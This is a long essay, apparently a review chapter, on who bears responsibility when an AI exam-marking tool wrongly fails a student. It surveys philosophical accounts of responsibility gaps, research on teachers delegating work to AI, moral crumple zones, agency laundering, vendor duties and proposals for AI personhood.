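The driver acted alone, whereas several people contributed to the mark. The model's 31 wouldn't have counted without the lecturer's approval, and he would have had nothing to approve without the model. Philosophers call this joint causation, and Kiener argues that each contributor is answerable for the whole harm. Dividing a fail among its contributors is as hard as dividing a death that took two assassins' bullets, since each assassin partly caused the death but neither caused a separate part of it.

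He treats two other patterns separately. If either bullet would have been enough, both assassins are fully responsible, because, as Michael Zimmerman argues, each person's responsibility doesn't shrink as more people join in. A backup that is never used causes nothing. If the department had a second marking model ready that would have given the student 33, its maker wouldn't have to answer for her fail.

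Applied to the 31, his two conditions give roughly these results:

| Party | Contribution | Had an obligation to guard against such errors? | Has to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Approved the mark | Yes, as a marker | Yes |
| Head of department | Chose the tool and the checking routine | Yes, as the person who set up the marking | Yes |
| Vendor's engineers and testers | Built and tested the model | Yes, for the uses they sold it for | Yes |
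| Moderator whose sample missed the script | Left the mark standing | Yes | Unclear |
| Maker of the general-purpose model that the vendor adapted | Supplied a component | Perhaps only in a general way | Doubtful |
| Former students whose scripts trained the model | Supplied examples | No | No |

The moderator is a difficult case because he did nothing to the mark, and Kiener deliberately leaves omissions aside. Leaving them out matters more in departments where a mark stands unless the student challenges it, because the lecturer may also have done nothing to it. Kiener mentions that philosophers who drop the causal condition would find even more people answerable.

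The people who have to answer for a decision need not admit fault. The lecturer can say that he read every script marked between 35 and 45 and that the student's was at 31. The head of department can explain why she thought the tool would mark more fairly than exhausted staff, and the vendor can show its test results. Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem depends on dividing responsibility into shares that add up to one, so it doesn't apply if responsibility can't be divided that way.

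### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Goetze accepts more of the gap argument than Kiener does, granting that nobody may be to blame for harm done by an autonomous system. He then turns to vicarious responsibility, or responsibility for what someone or something else does. In one of his examples, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. We expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin isn't hurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they didn't understand something about being parents.

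Goetze explains this with what he calls moral entanglement. The parents' past actions shaped the child so much that nobody can say exactly where their agency ends and the child's begins. Dog owners are entangled with their dogs in this way, and employees with their companies. The lorry driver is entangled with his own earlier self, because he can't stop asking what he might have done differently.

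Software developers are entangled with their systems for two reasons. They choose the training data, decide what the training will reward and judge when it is finished, so the system's behaviour reflects their intentions even when nobody wrote the rule behind a particular output. Their professional role also puts them in the best position to foresee and correct harm. When harm occurs, they should take on some of the duties of a person who was at fault, such as apologising, explaining what happened, compensating people where possible and changing the system. Goetze thinks this is better than imposing liability from above, because it relies on duties that people already recognise, and because liability alone leaves open what we should think of the people who pay.

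Entanglement also comes in degrees. A strong one obliges a person to take responsibility, while a weak one only gives them some reason to. According to Goetze, the strength depends on how important the connection is to the person's identity. Oddly, this means that one of the vendor's engineers who loves her work would owe the student more than a colleague who took the job for the salary, even if they wrote the code together. (The lecturer who taught the student may have a closer tie to her than either engineer.) Kiener's second condition avoids this difference between the engineers, because a person's obligations as an engineer don't depend on how much the job means to them.

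### Is an answer enough?

The student might reasonably object that she wanted a pass and got only explanations. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. No one is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but that isn't a gap because no one needs to be. So even people who think answerability is too limited to count as responsibility must explain what else we need once those involved have answered properly. If their answers reveal that someone was at fault, that person can still be blamed.

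One reply is Danaher's retribution gap, since people who have suffered harm often want to see someone punished, but that desire doesn't justify punishing a person who did nothing wrong. The student has a better complaint about repair, because Kiener's two conditions don't require anyone to change her mark. Gardner's idea seems to require more than Kiener takes from it. The lorry driver can't bring the child back, so an answer may be close to the best he can do. But if the university marks a script wrongly in June, it can still do the next best thing and mark it correctly in July.

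A re-mark would also help because an examiner who read the script could tell the student what was right and wrong in it. Kiener's answers leave this out. He stresses that being answerable doesn't require a detailed account of how the harm came about, so the lecturer can justify relying on the tool without knowing why it gave the student 31. The gap that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci described, in what people can explain to one another, therefore stays open.

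Another difficulty is the problem of many hands, in which several people must answer and each can send the person asking to someone else. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, still infers a responsibility gap from this, because no single link in the chain can rightly bear the blame. Kiener accepts the same facts and concludes that every link must answer. He admits that this creates a dilemma, because there are too many people to hold them all answerable in practice, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Responsibility is abundant on his view, but he writes that "we cannot use what we have".

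His solution to the dilemma is for someone to volunteer. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, he asked whether people could make themselves responsible for harm done by AI by declaring that they are. If the volunteer is already answerable, her declaration gives other people permission to come to her first, so they do her no injustice by singling her out. This avoids the obvious objection that a declaration can't create responsibility out of nothing. For example, the head of department could announce before the exams that students should bring complaints about the tool to her. If nobody volunteers, the dilemma remains.

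The problem may be less severe than Kiener suggests, because he also allows that people who are more responsible may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it can be right to approach them first. That would be a reason to choose some people over others, but it is hard to measure who is more responsible. If responsibility follows a person's causal contribution, the ranking depends on the theory of causation. Someone whose contribution was necessary counts for more than an assassin whose victim would have died anyway if the theory looks at what would have happened otherwise, but for less if it looks at how much energy each cause transfers. Neither theory is much use for comparing a lecturer with a software engineer. It would be simpler to start with whoever had the clearest duty to the student and the power to order a re-mark.

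The remaining worry is how distant some people are from the AI's decision. Champagne thinks that an autonomous robot's decisions are completely cut off from its makers, so that if it spontaneously murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. Kiener, almost at the opposite extreme, says that people would show disrespect if they walked away and denied any involvement, however small their contribution was. That is convincing for the vendor's lead engineer, but much less so for a tester who checked one module two years ago and has never heard of the university. Few people would call the tester callous for not writing to the student. The obligation condition ought to exclude him, but Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks, so the condition excludes hardly anyone. If it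 covered only people with specific duties concerning exam marks, it would still include the lead engineer but not the tester.

Distant contributors can also answer for what they claimed. Kou, in *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), argues that machine-learning researchers should be accountable for claims that don't hold up, including claims about practical benefits such as fairness or saved time, because people adopt methods on the basis of those claims. Figures alone don't persuade people, because someone has to explain what 90 per cent accuracy means for the user. Kou cites an analysis of a hundred papers from leading conferences, only two of which mentioned possible harms. If the vendor promised in its brochure that every kind of answer would be marked fairly, it is accountable for that promise, however far its engineers are from the student's script. But in the case of the 31, the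 vendor had published its error rates, so it has little to answer for on this test.

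## The view that professional judgement cannot be handed over

The arguments so far concern who should answer for the error when the marking model gives 31 to a student's script worth 62, although everyone took reasonable care. Defenders of professional judgement think the problem began earlier, because nobody read the script. They define professional judgement as a trained person's reasoned decision about a particular case, guided by the profession's values. A lecturer who approves a mark without reading the script hasn't made such a decision, even if the mark is correct.

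Surprisingly, this view implies that even if the model had given the student 62, she would have had a complaint, as would every other student whose script went unread, including those who got the mark they deserved. But it also makes it easier to assign fault when the mark is 31. The lecturer and his head of department owed it to her to have someone read her script, and they chose a procedure in which most scripts would go unread. They can be at fault for that even though nobody could have predicted the error.

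### Predicting a mark and giving one

A marking model estimates the mark examiners would give an answer, while an examiner decides what the answer is worth. This difference remains even if their marks always match. Similarly, even if someone could predict every jury verdict correctly, we wouldn't convict people based on those predictions.

The educational theorist Gert Biesta gives a reason for this view of teachers' decisions. He objects to asking "what works" in education without asking what it is meant to work for, and he distinguishes three purposes. Qualification means gaining knowledge and skills, socialisation means coming to share the ways of a discipline or a society, and subjectification means becoming someone who thinks and acts independently. These purposes can conflict. Suppose a cautious student takes a risk and hands in an original essay that gets the method wrong. A low mark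 and a page of corrections would serve her qualification but might discourage her from taking such a risk again. Her teacher has to decide how much each purpose matters for this student at this point. Past data can show what usually happens to students like her, but not which outcome to prefer.

*Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* (2026) argues that AI can produce useful outputs and help with limited tasks, but that teaching is not a set of separate procedures that can be automated one by one.

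This argument fits feedback and lesson planning much better than exam marks. If the lecturer gave the student 62 because passing would be good for her, he would be cheating the other students. An examiner is supposed to judge the answer, and in many universities doesn't know whose it is. So anyone who wants humans to keep marking exams needs a different reason.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *Bullshit universities*, base their argument on the difference between testimony and evidence. If people come into a building carrying wet umbrellas, you can infer that it is raining, although nobody has told you so. Telling someone something is an act, and we can criticise a person who does it dishonestly or carelessly. Nobody can hold a machine responsible in this way, so its outputs are at best evidence, like the umbrellas. By this reasoning, if a reliable model gives a student's answer a mark of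 62, that is good evidence that the answer deserves 62, but nobody has told the student what her answer is worth until somebody endorses the mark.

The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech made without regard for the truth, though it may happen to be true. Sparrow and Flenady also make a more radical claim, that AI outputs are strictly meaningless, because words get their meaning partly from what a speaker is then committed to saying and doing. They borrow Robert Brandom's example of a small child who announces that the house is on fire and goes on playing with her teddy bear. The argument about marks doesn't need the claim about meaning, but it does assume that a mark is a verdict. Some marks are more like thermometer readings, which we accept even though a thermometer can't testify.

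A lecturer who reads the script and agrees with the model's mark of 62 makes that judgement his own, so sign-off ought to satisfy Sparrow and Flenady in principle. They think it is naive in practice. Drawing on research into automation in other settings, they predict that if a tool's marks are usually right, teachers will stop reading the work, and universities will still hold them responsible when something goes wrong. They also doubt that universities will keep paying people for work that a machine does more cheaply. Students would then have little reason to try: "if nobody takes my work seriously, why should I do so?"

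Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that universities prepared the way for AI marking. Classes have grown, staff on insecure contracts teach subjects outside their expertise, and markers use good writing as a rough sign of understanding. But these conditions weaken the comparison between human and AI marking, since the alternative to the model may be a tired person marking almost as mechanically at midnight. Sparrow and Flenady want smaller classes, which would help. Until universities provide them, though, the objection to AI marking also applies to a good deal of marking done without AI.

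### What routine work does for teachers

The usual case for handing marking and planning to AI is that it would reduce teachers' workload and give them more time for their students. Buck (2026) rejects this case in the opinion piece *Why Teachers Shouldn’t Offload Their Busywork to AI*, but reports that teachers spend more than 29 hours a week on tasks other than teaching.

One reply is that the tasks are part of how teachers come to care about their students. It comes from an article that an AI company, OwnYourAI, summarises in *Teachers' Busywork, Moral Entanglement, and the Automation of Responsibility*. The article draws on moral entanglement, Goetze's idea that a person's identity can become bound up with someone else's conduct, and applies it to teachers. The tie is probably stronger after a year with a class than after a week.

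According to OwnYourAI, the article traces teachers' entanglement to their personal relationships with students, their membership of a community of learning, and role duties they have come to value for themselves. Much of this entanglement comes from dull work. A teacher who marks thirty exercise books finds out that one girl has stopped finishing her answers. A teacher who plans a lesson has to think about what this class found difficult last time, and even taking the register involves recognising each child. If software takes over these tasks, teachers and students deal with each other less often and less deeply, and the teacher feels less responsible for how the students get on. Teachers who feel responsible do things that no contract requires, such as staying behind to find out why the girl stopped.

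The article also predicts that AI will replace some of the old busywork with new work, such as reviewing the software's output. Careful reviewing depends on the same willingness to take trouble over students that, according to the article, the software wears away.

The first difficulty is that the argument concerns how responsible teachers feel, and a lecturer who feels nothing about the 31 still has to answer for it. Here, delegation threatens the forward-looking kind of responsibility, the habit of preventing harm before anyone complains. The second is that the argument suits some teachers better than others. A primary teacher who marks her own class's books learns about children she will see tomorrow, but a lecturer marking 120 anonymous scripts in June doesn't learn about any particular student. He may learn something useful about what his course failed to teach, but that doesn't tie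 him to the student who failed.

Evidence for the general mechanism is thin. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) covers work on "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, but most of that work is conceptual and narrative reviews. The scoping review also mentions one quasi-experimental classroom study, whose modest result is consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection.

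### An experiment with delegated planning

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a large randomised trial in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. The trial is relevant to the busywork argument only where it concerns lesson preparation. It followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students over ten weeks in spring 2025, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The researchers released a draft in June 2026, and no peer-reviewed journal had published it by July.

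*The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a commentary on the draft, explains the trial's design. The researchers randomised 85 subject departments in 14 schools, because teachers in a department often share materials. One group taught as usual. The second received a ChatGPT-based assistant linked to official curriculum materials, with an hour's training, and the third received the same tool plus emails reporting and encouraging its use. Teachers in the first group could still use any other AI they liked, so the trial measures the effect of a school providing a convenient tool and doesn't compare teaching with AI to teaching without it.

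Students whose teachers had the tool rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between the middle of a class and the 46th percentile. Average exam results didn't change. But Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that among students of lower-performing teachers, whose classes had scored worse beforehand, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. External examiners set the exams, so the teachers' marking can't explain the fall in achievement.

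About two-thirds of the logged conversations were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and tests. Only 16 per cent concerned tasks such as correcting misconceptions or adapting work for different students, and the median conversation contained two prompts. Teachers seem to have taken what the tool gave them, although some may have edited it afterwards in another program.

Kirschner thinks the results bear out something close to the judgement view. He argues that teachers come to understand both the material and the class by choosing examples and anticipating misunderstandings, so a tool that does the preparation removes part of the teaching. He may be right, but the researchers didn't watch any lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say why motivation fell. Sungu himself suspects that generated material lacks the teacher's personal voice, and that stronger teachers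 revise it while weaker ones use it unchanged. The results also need caution because the researchers didn't measure motivation at the start, so they depend on random assignment having made the groups alike, and because many exam scores were bunched near the top of the scale.

The trial is informative about one common form of delegated planning, in which teachers receive a decent tool, a little training and no particular instruction to check its work. Students with the weakest teachers did worst, so the teachers who most needed help with planning apparently couldn't make good use of it. The trial is much weaker evidence about responsibility, because the researchers didn't ask whether teachers felt less responsible for their students, as the busywork argument predicts they would. The results also don't settle who should answer for the fall in achievement. A teacher could say that the school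 gave her the tool and trained her to use it, and the school could reply that it never told her to hand out first drafts. Sungu and his colleagues see a principal–agent problem, in which someone acting for others has interests that differ from theirs. A teacher who delegates planning may save time while her students learn less.

### Where teachers draw the line

Few teachers refuse AI altogether, and their reasons for keeping some tasks don't always match the philosophers'. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan. Six of the teachers worked in government schools and five in private ones, with one each from a charity-run (NGO) school and a vocational institute. Their classes ranged from about six pupils to seventy. The researchers classified how much of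 each of twelve tasks the teacher would hand over, and five of the tasks show the pattern:

| Task | No AI | Ideas, formatting or checking only | Draft or more | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson planning | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

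Farooq and colleagues explain most of this by whether the teacher had a standard for checking the result. A teacher can compare a worksheet with the textbook, and one who had AI draft a twelve-question paper found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for papers and kept checking them. Learning objectives were different, because teachers checked the rest of the lesson against them. One teacher let AI propose the activities but decided herself what the pupils should learn. Biesta would approve of that division, because it leaves the question of purpose to the teacher. But it also suggests that teaching can be divided into separate tasks more easily than *Why teaching resists automation* allows.

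The teachers nearly agreed about emotional support because it depends on knowing a particular child, which no rubric covers. One teacher used AI to analyse his pupils' marks question by question, but refused to let a forecast based on marks decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital. The two who accepted AI help with encouraging messages either told the AI about the student's circumstances first or weighed its suggestions against them. A simpler explanation for the other eleven may be that they think care has to come from the person who cares.

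Teachers' views on AI marking differed largely by type of school. Four of the five private-school teachers would accept at least a draft from AI, compared with one of the six government-school teachers. Those who accepted AI marking and explained their terms wanted the model to have a rubric or marking criteria. The government-school teachers who refused could have checked the results against their answer keys, but they thought students expected to see the teacher's own effort. One feared that students would see AI-assisted checking as a shortcut. The only student in the study was more forgiving, and accepted AI wording in feedback as long as the teacher had read the work and made the judgement.

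This small study relies on what people said they did or would do, and one researcher assigned all the codes. Pakistani schools also follow prescribed textbooks closely, which gives teachers firmer standards to check against than in many other places. Still, these teachers mostly kept a task because they couldn't check the result, because the task required knowing the child, or because pupils wanted to see them do it, and only the first two reasons have much to do with judgement.

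### Delegation without abdication

If checking is what matters, a teacher can delegate a good deal and still exercise judgement. Yao (2026) defends a version of this view in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* Yao imagines an AI that carries out any task perfectly once someone has specified it, but has no authority to choose the goals or to answer for the results. People would still have to choose the goals and answer for the results, and they can lose the ability to do so while the outputs still look excellent. Yao calls this loss capacity dissolution. For example, a public agency might send out correct decisions for years before an applicant asks why the rule exists and finds that nobody she can reach knows.

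The remedy is to keep delegating on certain conditions. Yao names five, and they translate fairly directly to the marking tool:

- People can still shape the goals. Lecturers decide what the exam rewards, and can change it.
- They can connect an output to reasons. Someone can tell the student why her answer got 31, in terms she can use.
- They can object and obtain a remedy, which here would mean a re-mark by a person with the authority to change the mark.
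- They still take part in the practice. Lecturers mark some scripts unaided, and new staff see difficult ones.
- They can fall back on another method if depending on the tool becomes dangerous.

No single person has to meet all these conditions, and they become stricter as the stakes rise. Yao also suggests asking, before any deployment, "what will people stop learning if this system works?" If the answer is something like how to add up marks, nothing is lost.

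A lecturer who approves 120 marks in two hours fails the second condition, and after a few years he may fail the fourth. The department could fix both problems by having him mark thirty scripts before he sees the model's figures and by giving him time to read the doubtful scripts. Sparrow and Flenady would expect the thirty to become ten and then none, because each cut would save money and nothing visible would go wrong. Yao sees the same danger, and describes abdication as a series of individually defensible local decisions. They differ mainly on whether institutions can be trusted to keep such measures in place. The Turkish trial gives some support to the pessimists, since an hour's training evidently wasn't enough for the weaker teachers.

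Another disagreement would remain however much maintenance was done. Under Yao's conditions, a department could give most of its students marks that no person had considered, as long as anyone who asked could get reasons and a proper reconsideration. The stricter view is that every student is owed a human reader, whether or not they ask for one. This is a demanding standard, and its defenders have to explain what a student loses when the mark is right but no person has read the work. Sparrow and Flenady answer that the student loses recognition, because students learn that their thinking counts when other people take it seriously. This argument is quite persuasive for a dissertation but much less so for a single question on a weekly test.

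### A quiz and an essay

Marking a multiple-choice test against an answer key takes no judgement, because someone has already used theirs to decide what to ask, which answers are right and what score should count as a pass. Sparrow and Flenady concede that machines can, within limits, find students' errors and supply the correct answers. One of the Punjab teachers accepted AI marking for multiple-choice questions but insisted on a full rubric for everything else. A teacher who lets a machine mark a multiple-choice test has not abandoned their profession.

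Marking a quiz takes more judgement when pupils write their own answers. Suppose a history quiz asks for a cause of the First World War, and the key lists alliances, nationalism and the assassination in Sarajevo. A pupil writes "railway timetables". This is wrong according to the key, but the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that mobilisation timetables helped push the powers into war, and a teacher who knows that has to decide whether the pupil does too. So even a quiz with a key needs a person to mark the answers its author didn't foresee.

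For an essay, nearly every answer is of that kind. A rubric may reward "a coherent argument", but someone has to decide whether this argument is coherent, and careful examiners can disagree about it. A teacher can compare a marked quiz with its key in under a minute, so she can delegate the marking, verify all of it and still save time. To verify that an essay deserves 31, the lecturer has to read it and decide what it is worth, which means marking it himself. The model can point him to a weak paragraph, but the more he relies on its pointers, the less he is checking its work. Most of the time he saves on essays therefore comes from checking them less.

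Yao thinks that preserving people's capacities becomes essential when a system affects something important, its output counts as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or seek a revision. Even a multiple-choice test comes close to meeting all three conditions when it decides university places. Candidates need someone who can remove a bad question and correct every mark that depended on it, but a machine can read their answer sheets.

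None of this refutes the reason the government-school teachers gave. If pupils work harder when they believe their teacher marked the quiz, she may be right to mark it by hand, even though doing so takes no judgement. A school could test whether they do work harder.

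## The view that the institution should answer, not the teacher

The lecturer who signed off the 38 was using a marking tool that his department had chosen and bought. The department also gave him 120 scripts to get through and let approving a proposed mark count as marking. On the fourth view, whoever chooses a system, sets it up and saves money from it should answer to the people it harms, even if someone more junior approved the result.

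Part of the case is that the department can learn more about the tool's errors than the lecturer can. If the tool gets 2 per cent of scripts badly wrong, it makes two or three such errors in the lecturer's batch, and his screen does not show which they are. The department has all 4,000 of the year's scripts and could re-mark a sample to find out which kinds of answer the tool handles badly. Unlike the lecturer, it can also change the workload or drop the tool.

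The rest of the argument is about who benefits. The tool saves about thirty-eight hours on each batch, and the department decides how to use them. If the department keeps that time while the student suffers the errors and the lecturer takes the blame, it benefits from a risk it has passed to other people.

### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains why blame tends to reach someone like the lecturer anyway. A person in a moral crumple zone has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

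One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could no longer work and control passed to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the opposite of what a stalling aircraft needs. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

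French investigators listed the crew's training and the feedback from the aircraft's systems among the causes, along with the crew's mistakes. American headlines focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish points to two American rules that push blame towards pilots. One makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and its wording has stayed the same for decades while automation has taken over much of the flying. The other, on certification, counts an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers accidents that arise from the way pilots and automation interact. In such an accident the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can officially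 have failed. Pilots who mostly monitor also get out of practice, which leaves them less prepared when they have to take over.

The lecturer's position is similar. If the vendor sells the tool for use with a human check, any wrong mark that reaches a student formally counts as a failure of that check. He has to notice the one wrong mark after approving dozens of sensible ones, and each batch he approves this way leaves him more out of practice at marking.

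The comparison has limits, though, because the pilots had a few minutes of alarms and confusion, while the lecturer had hours and could have read the scripts near the pass mark. Elish's term describes blame that falls on the wrong person, and he deserves some of the blame for the 38. The term fits the 31 better, since there he had checked with reasonable care.

Not every operator ends up as a crumple zone. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests some reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could detect the malfunction only when patients reported pain. And the machine had failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the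 airliner's systems had worked as designed. By this reasoning, the lecturer is more exposed if one student complains loudly in results week than if a pattern of wrong marks emerges slowly. A marking tool with a published error rate is also more like the airliner than the Therac-25, because it is expected to give some wrong marks.

Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and the coverage of them, mostly American, and she writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Psychologists have tested in experiments whether ordinary people over-blame the nearest human. Elish isn't against automation, and notes that it has made flying much safer.

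### Laundering a decision

A moral crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, describe a more active way of avoiding responsibility, in which a person or organisation uses some process to distance itself from its own decision. They call it agency laundering, after money laundering, which mixes illegal cash with a legal business's takings so that it looks respectable.

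In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston being a substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things gave off). The chair has the power to do this alone but wants to avoid the row. So the chair appoints a committee of people who are sure to vote for abolition, and tells everyone who protests that the committee decided. According to Rubel and colleagues, an agent launders their agency when five conditions hold:

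1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. The agent ensures that something else, such as a committee or a piece of software, is among the causes of what happens there.
3. The agent credits that other thing, openly or by implication, with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far the agent caused what happened.
5. Because of that, the agent fails to account adequately for things they are responsible for.

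The last condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also wants to abolish the subject and knows any committee would agree, but appoints one because he or she believes in democratic government. This chair owes the department an explanation of why the committee exists, and can answer truthfully.

Their education case is Houston's school district, which used software called EVAAS when deciding which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimates each teacher's effect on students' test scores, and the district defended it as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that a student's progress and a teacher's contribution to it are different quantities. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association, which noted that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. The district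 told dismissed teachers that they were ineffective, which was probably untrue of many. The teachers couldn't easily check their scores, because recalculating one score meant recalculating all of them.

Suppose the head of the student's department bought the marking tool to cut costs, advertised it as consistent and impartial, and told the student that "the system" gave her 38. The head would meet all five conditions. Now suppose the tool and the marks were the same, but she had told students before the exam that the tool saved money, that it got about one script in fifty badly wrong, and that she thought the saving was worth it. The students might have been furious, but she would not have laundered anything.

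Agency laundering therefore requires an agent who is responsible all along, unlike a responsibility gap. The decision itself need not be bad. Rubel and colleagues allow that someone can carry out their other duties properly and still launder their agency by keeping people from asking for their reasons.

The test's weakness is that it depends on reasons outsiders can't see. The two department heads look exactly alike to the protesters. The student could tell which kind she was dealing with only if the department had written down, when it bought the tool, why it wanted the tool and how many errors it was willing to accept.

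The two processes can also affect the same mark. The head of department blames the tool and the vendor cites the lecturer's signature, which leaves the lecturer with nobody else to hold responsible.

### Who does the repairs

*When AI Breaks, Teachers Repair* (Yin, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether front-line staff absorb a system's failures. The researchers held eight focus groups with 26 schoolteachers in the American Midwest between July and November 2025. Teachers used a web tool to write up cases in which classroom AI had gone wrong or might go wrong, then discussed them.

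The teachers had found that automated marking and feedback software penalised creative answers and marked synonyms wrong, even when they supplied detailed rubrics. It also contradicted what they had taught, and confused students asked them whose judgement counted. One teacher said that the tool made more work, because teachers had to correct its feedback as well as give their own.

Their other complaints were mostly predictions. They expected administrators who had paid for a tool to press them to use it, and they expected to have to look into every alert. They also worried that principals would use monitoring software to judge teachers. One teacher gave the example of a principal who became concerned about the teacher's classroom management because the system flagged more students in that class than in others.

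Yin and colleagues conclude that teachers have to act on AI systems' outputs and answer for the consequences, without any real say in choosing or evaluating the systems. They want teachers to take part in procurement, have the right to report outputs that don't fit their classes, and be protected from evaluation by indicators they never endorsed.

The study supports the claim about work better than the claim about blame. Teachers who spoke from experience described extra labour, but few described reprimands. Because the researchers asked for examples of breakdowns, the study can't show how often classroom AI breaks down. In *Situated AI ethics*, Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a conceptual comparison of seven countries, including England, Finland and South Korea. They write that schools and governments often expect teachers to act as "moral gatekeepers"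 of AI without giving them enough support.

Scholars who write about AI in universities tend to assign the duties differently. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed the titles and abstracts of 366 works on generative AI in higher education published between November 2022 and August 2026. Poudyal picked out 166 expressions of duty, such as "must", "should" and "responsible for", and sorted them by who was supposed to bear the duty.

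| Bearer of the duty | Number |
|---|---|
| Institution or policy | 37 |
| Nobody in particular | 33 |
| "Assessment", "curriculum" or a similar word standing in for an institution or educator | 30 |
| Educators | 20 |
| Researchers and authors | 18 |
| AI systems (limits on how people should use them) | 12 |
| Students | 6 |
| Vendors and developers | 2 |
| Other, including remarks that assign no duty | 8 |

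Institutions appear almost twice as often as educators, so the view that institutions should answer is common among these scholars, at least in their writing. But 63 of the 166 expressions name no person or body. "Assessment must change", for example, does not specify whether the lecturer, the exam board or the head of department has to change it. None of the twelve expressions about AI systems assigns consequences to a system. Vendors are rarely mentioned, although they control the training data, the updates and access to the model.

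These counts describe how scholars write, so they are weak evidence about who answers when a mark is wrong. Poudyal's search favoured works that discuss responsibility openly, and an article with ten pages on vendors would be counted as not mentioning them if its abstract didn't. The sorting relied on simple rules that no second researcher has checked, and more than 60 per cent of the texts date from 2026.

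Poudyal proposes that duties should follow control. Vendors would answer for the documented features of their systems and for what they promise in contracts, and institutions for what they buy and how they support their staff. Educators would answer for tasks and feedback within their authority, and students for their judgements once they have had the training to make them.

### Why not the vendor?

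By that standard, the vendor should answer for a lot. It chose the examples the model learned from, and it may be able to change the model overnight. If it collects the data, it can also see how the tool performs at every university that uses it.

But the vendor makes its promises to the university, so what a student can expect from the vendor depends largely on what the university asked for. A careful university would want error rates for different kinds of answer, a ban on changes to the model during marking, and a chance to test every update on old scripts. It would also settle in advance who pays for re-marking. A careless university might accept a clause that makes the customer check every output, which would move the risk from the vendor to the university. The sign-off procedure would then move it to the lecturer.

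A department may not expect a vendor to update its software in the middle of exam season, but it agreed to a contract that allowed this, so it still has something to explain. The vendor's control over the software is a good reason for the university to claim its money back, but not for sending a student to argue with a company that doesn't know her. A single school may have little power to negotiate better terms, which is a reason for a district or ministry to do it. Some people want vendors to answer directly to those their software affects, and job applicants are suing Workday, a maker of hiring software, to try to make it do so.

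### Could the system answer for itself?

The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to group agents such as companies. Companies aren't human, yet people resent them for breaking promises and courts fine them. If that makes sense, a machine isn't exempt from responsibility merely because it isn't human, and whether it can be responsible depends on what it is able to do.

The university does much better on that question than the marking model. A university can hear a complaint, give its reasons, change its policy and pay compensation from its own funds. The model can generate an apology, but it has no funds and cannot decide whether the department uses it next year. For tools like this one, the analogy therefore mostly strengthens the case for holding the university responsible.

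In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, set aside the question of what machines are really like. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical purposes. They think societies can separate these rights and duties, so an AI system could face sanctions without having a vote. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a judgment when the owner is abroad or hidden. They worry most about an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

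They argue that a simpler rule, requiring every AI system to have an identifiable owner or guardian, is insufficient. Owners can die or hide, and those who are present may escape liability by arguing that they didn't control or foresee the decision. The first problem doesn't arise for a marking tool that a university bought from an identifiable company. The second is Matthias's argument used as a legal defence, and courts have ways to deal with it, since they already hold employers liable for what employees do. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to build on such rules. Courts could attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or organisations that developed, deployed or used it, without making the system a legal person.

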